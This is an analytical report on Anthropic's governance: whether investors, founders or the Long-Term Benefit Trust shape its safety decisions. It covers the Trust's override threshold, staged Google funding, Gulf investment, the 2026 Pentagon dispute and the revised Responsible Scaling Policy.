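ICONIQ has less than 2% of the general vote and no known seat on the board, so any effect it has on Anthropic's safety decisions must come by other means. Commentators disagree about how much influence investors have, and some think the founders are the bigger problem. Their arguments concern investors in general, or Amazon and Google, and none singles out ICONIQ.

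### Could investors get rid of the Trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued before obtaining Anthropic's charter that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not yet said how large a supermajority of stockholders was needed to override the trustees. If Amazon and Google held enough stock, they might need few other stockholders to reach it. Even if stockholders never overrode the trustees, trustees who feared losing their power might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

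Stein-Perlman also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence. He reasoned that the company could easily have published the percentages, so it probably kept them private because they made the Trust look weak. He was only partly right, since the charter he later obtained set an 85% threshold, which would be hard to reach. Anthropic filed the trust agreement itself in October 2026, among the exhibits that Rijo describes, after the trustees had worked for three years under terms that outsiders couldn't read.

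The lawyers who helped design the Trust defend the override as a protection for stockholders. Five people who choose their own successors could misuse their control of a company, and no one knew in 2023 how this experiment would turn out. Stein-Perlman accepted much of this argument and objected mainly to the secrecy. He did not want the Trust to have as much power as possible, and thought others might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

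Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the override makes the Trust workable. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever holdings from their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there.

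Fried concludes that guardians no one can remove may take a stand so damaging that they lose both the dispute and their power. He expects Anthropic's trustees to be more careful because investors can dismiss them. He told Gioino that the trustees can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far."

Stein-Perlman and Fried agree that trustees may give way when investors object strongly, but disagree about whether that is good. Fried's argument works well for ordinary disagreements, where a trustee who backs down can try again later, but poorly for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because there may be no later chance. Anthropic created the Trust for such rare, extreme events.

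Gioino's article appeared in June 2026, before the founders gained their majority of the general vote. If any override survives, investors probably can't use it without the founders, so the trustees now have more reason to worry about annoying the founders than annoying ICONIQ.

### Pressure that needs no votes

OpenAI's investors could not vote out its board in November 2023, but they still got the outcome they wanted. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

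The episode is better evidence about power than about safety. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, but an independent review cited by Stokel-Walker attributed the board's action to a breakdown in trust. The investors' influence is also hard to separate from the employees', because the employees' threat to leave was credible only while Microsoft offered them jobs.

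Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty, because they can't make researchers stay or investors buy more stock. OpenAI has since given a safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, according to Stokel-Walker. The Trust would instead have to work through its directors, which would give staff and investors time to organize.

An investor can also apply pressure by paying in stages. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if the company met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo found that the contract lets Google tie the later money to revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months of extra testing and revenue fell below a target as a result, the company could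 lose access to billions of dollars on top of the lost sales, even if Google never voted or complained. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how likely that is.

Google's conditional money matters less since the listing. Zinner explains that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the listing, which counted toward its commitment and left another $10 billion subject to conditions. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of those two sums combined. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

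Anthropic's spending plans are a stronger source of pressure. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Mowshowitz's total for computing is closer to $800 billion. By either count, Anthropic has enough money on hand to cover between a quarter and a third of what it has promised to pay. The rest has to come from sales or new financing, so a long delay to its best product would be expensive regardless of who elected the board.

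### Founders in control and a quiet Trust

Mowshowitz is more concerned about the founders. On his reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their Class F share, and the Trust will take over only after enough of them leave. Even then, the Trust looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

The Trust's membership gives that some support. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. But the four trustees in office in October 2026 were best known for work in global health, national security, central banking and astrophysics. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, had left the Trust, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

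The trustees are generalists, but that may not matter much because their main job is to choose directors, which takes sound judgment about people. They would, however, have to recognize a dangerous decision early enough to replace the directors behind it. The trustees were slow to fill their seats on the board and are not publicly known to have removed anyone. This could mean that they are passive or that they have mostly agreed with management, and neither explanation requires pressure from investors.

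Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his account, the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If the founders believe that, they will feel commercial pressure even if shareholders can't vote them out. But a prospectus is a legal document meant to sell stock and prevent lawsuits, so it is a weak guide to what the founders would do in a crisis.

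### The case that the structure protects safety

Anthropic presents founder control as a way to protect its mission. In its filing, the company calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Shareholders who wanted faster releases could not outvote the founders, whose power is limited by the Trust's right to choose most of the board.

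Some writers treat this protection as a drawback for investors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, though the trustees could do so only through their directors. Fried told Gioino that having to win over the Trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Some delay is intended, because the company may need to stop and test a dangerous model.

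In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and has studied unequal voting rights, discussed the harder problem of what would make a company keep its safety precautions when they conflict sharply with profit. Limiting shareholders' votes is only part of an answer. The co-founders' own shares are worth well over $100 billion. Their pledges to give most of that away reduce what they personally stand to gain, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support.

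The listing may add to the pressure, as Kahn expected. Employees can now see every day how a decision has affected the value of their stock. A shareholder who dislikes a safety decision can sell at once, and if many do, it will be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

### Gulf money in the Series F

Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on these arguments. The first came just before ICONIQ's round. Anthropic had turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security, but in July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees in an internal message, which leaked, that the company would seek money from the Gulf. According to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Amodei wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that without that money "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

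Amodei wanted these investments to be "purely financial," so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company, but he doubted this would fully work. The hope of more money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power," he wrote, and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. Critics of investor influence fear the same pressure, which does not depend on votes.

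About six weeks later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in the Series F. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. ICONIQ had helped Amodei meet the Qatari fund that year, but the reason Amodei gave in his message for seeking Gulf money was competition for capital, not advice from ICONIQ.

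There is no public evidence that Qatar asked for anything beyond a stake or that the Trust acted. The episode is good evidence that the need for capital can change Anthropic's policy on whose money to accept, because the chief executive said so at the time. But nothing public connects Qatar's investment to how Anthropic tests or releases its models.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful military uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A day before the Pentagon's February 27 deadline, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he said would force every military contractor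 to stop using its technology.

*Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ICONIQ and Lightspeed had been in contact with Anthropic's executives. One source said the two firms were also talking to other investors about possible solutions. Reuters does not say what ICONIQ proposed, or whether it wanted Anthropic to give up either restriction.

The investors all wanted to avoid a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and some investors feared the dispute would scare those customers away. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonizing officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." But some also thought he could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and customers who admired the company's position.

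Anthropic's investors disagreed about its standoff with the Pentagon, so they had no single view to impose. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain more than it lost, and thought it had done the right thing either way. Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others.

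Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other backers were also silent in public. Their silence may not mean a lack of support, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

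Anthropic softened its tone but kept both restrictions. Amodei told investors on March 3 that the company would keep working toward a solution with the Pentagon. Later that week he confirmed that the designation was official and apologized for a leaked memo that had called OpenAI's employees "gullible," according to Fortune (2026). The embarrassment of the leak is enough to explain the apology, though it came only a few days after the investors complained about his manner. Anthropic went to court over the designation, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had asked a full appeals court to rehear the case.

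The Trust is not known to have acted, although directors it had elected held half of the occupied board seats at the time. Anthropic kept its restrictions even though investors had direct access to the chief executive and a strong financial reason to want a settlement. That counts against the claim that large investors can dictate policy, but the test was limited. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store during the dispute. Holding back a major model would probably cost far more and win fewer customers.

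### A weaker promise to pause

Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for stronger models, in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead.

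The revision came in the same month as the $30 billion Series G, which ICONIQ co-led. Investors who wanted faster releases would have welcomed the revision, but none is known to have asked for it. The earlier policy required the board to consult the Trust about changes, and the trustees are not known to have objected.

Competition with other AI companies could explain the change even if no shareholder asked for it. Mowshowitz found a similar position in the October prospectus. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The founders held that position even though investors would soon be unable to outvote them, so they probably believe in it.
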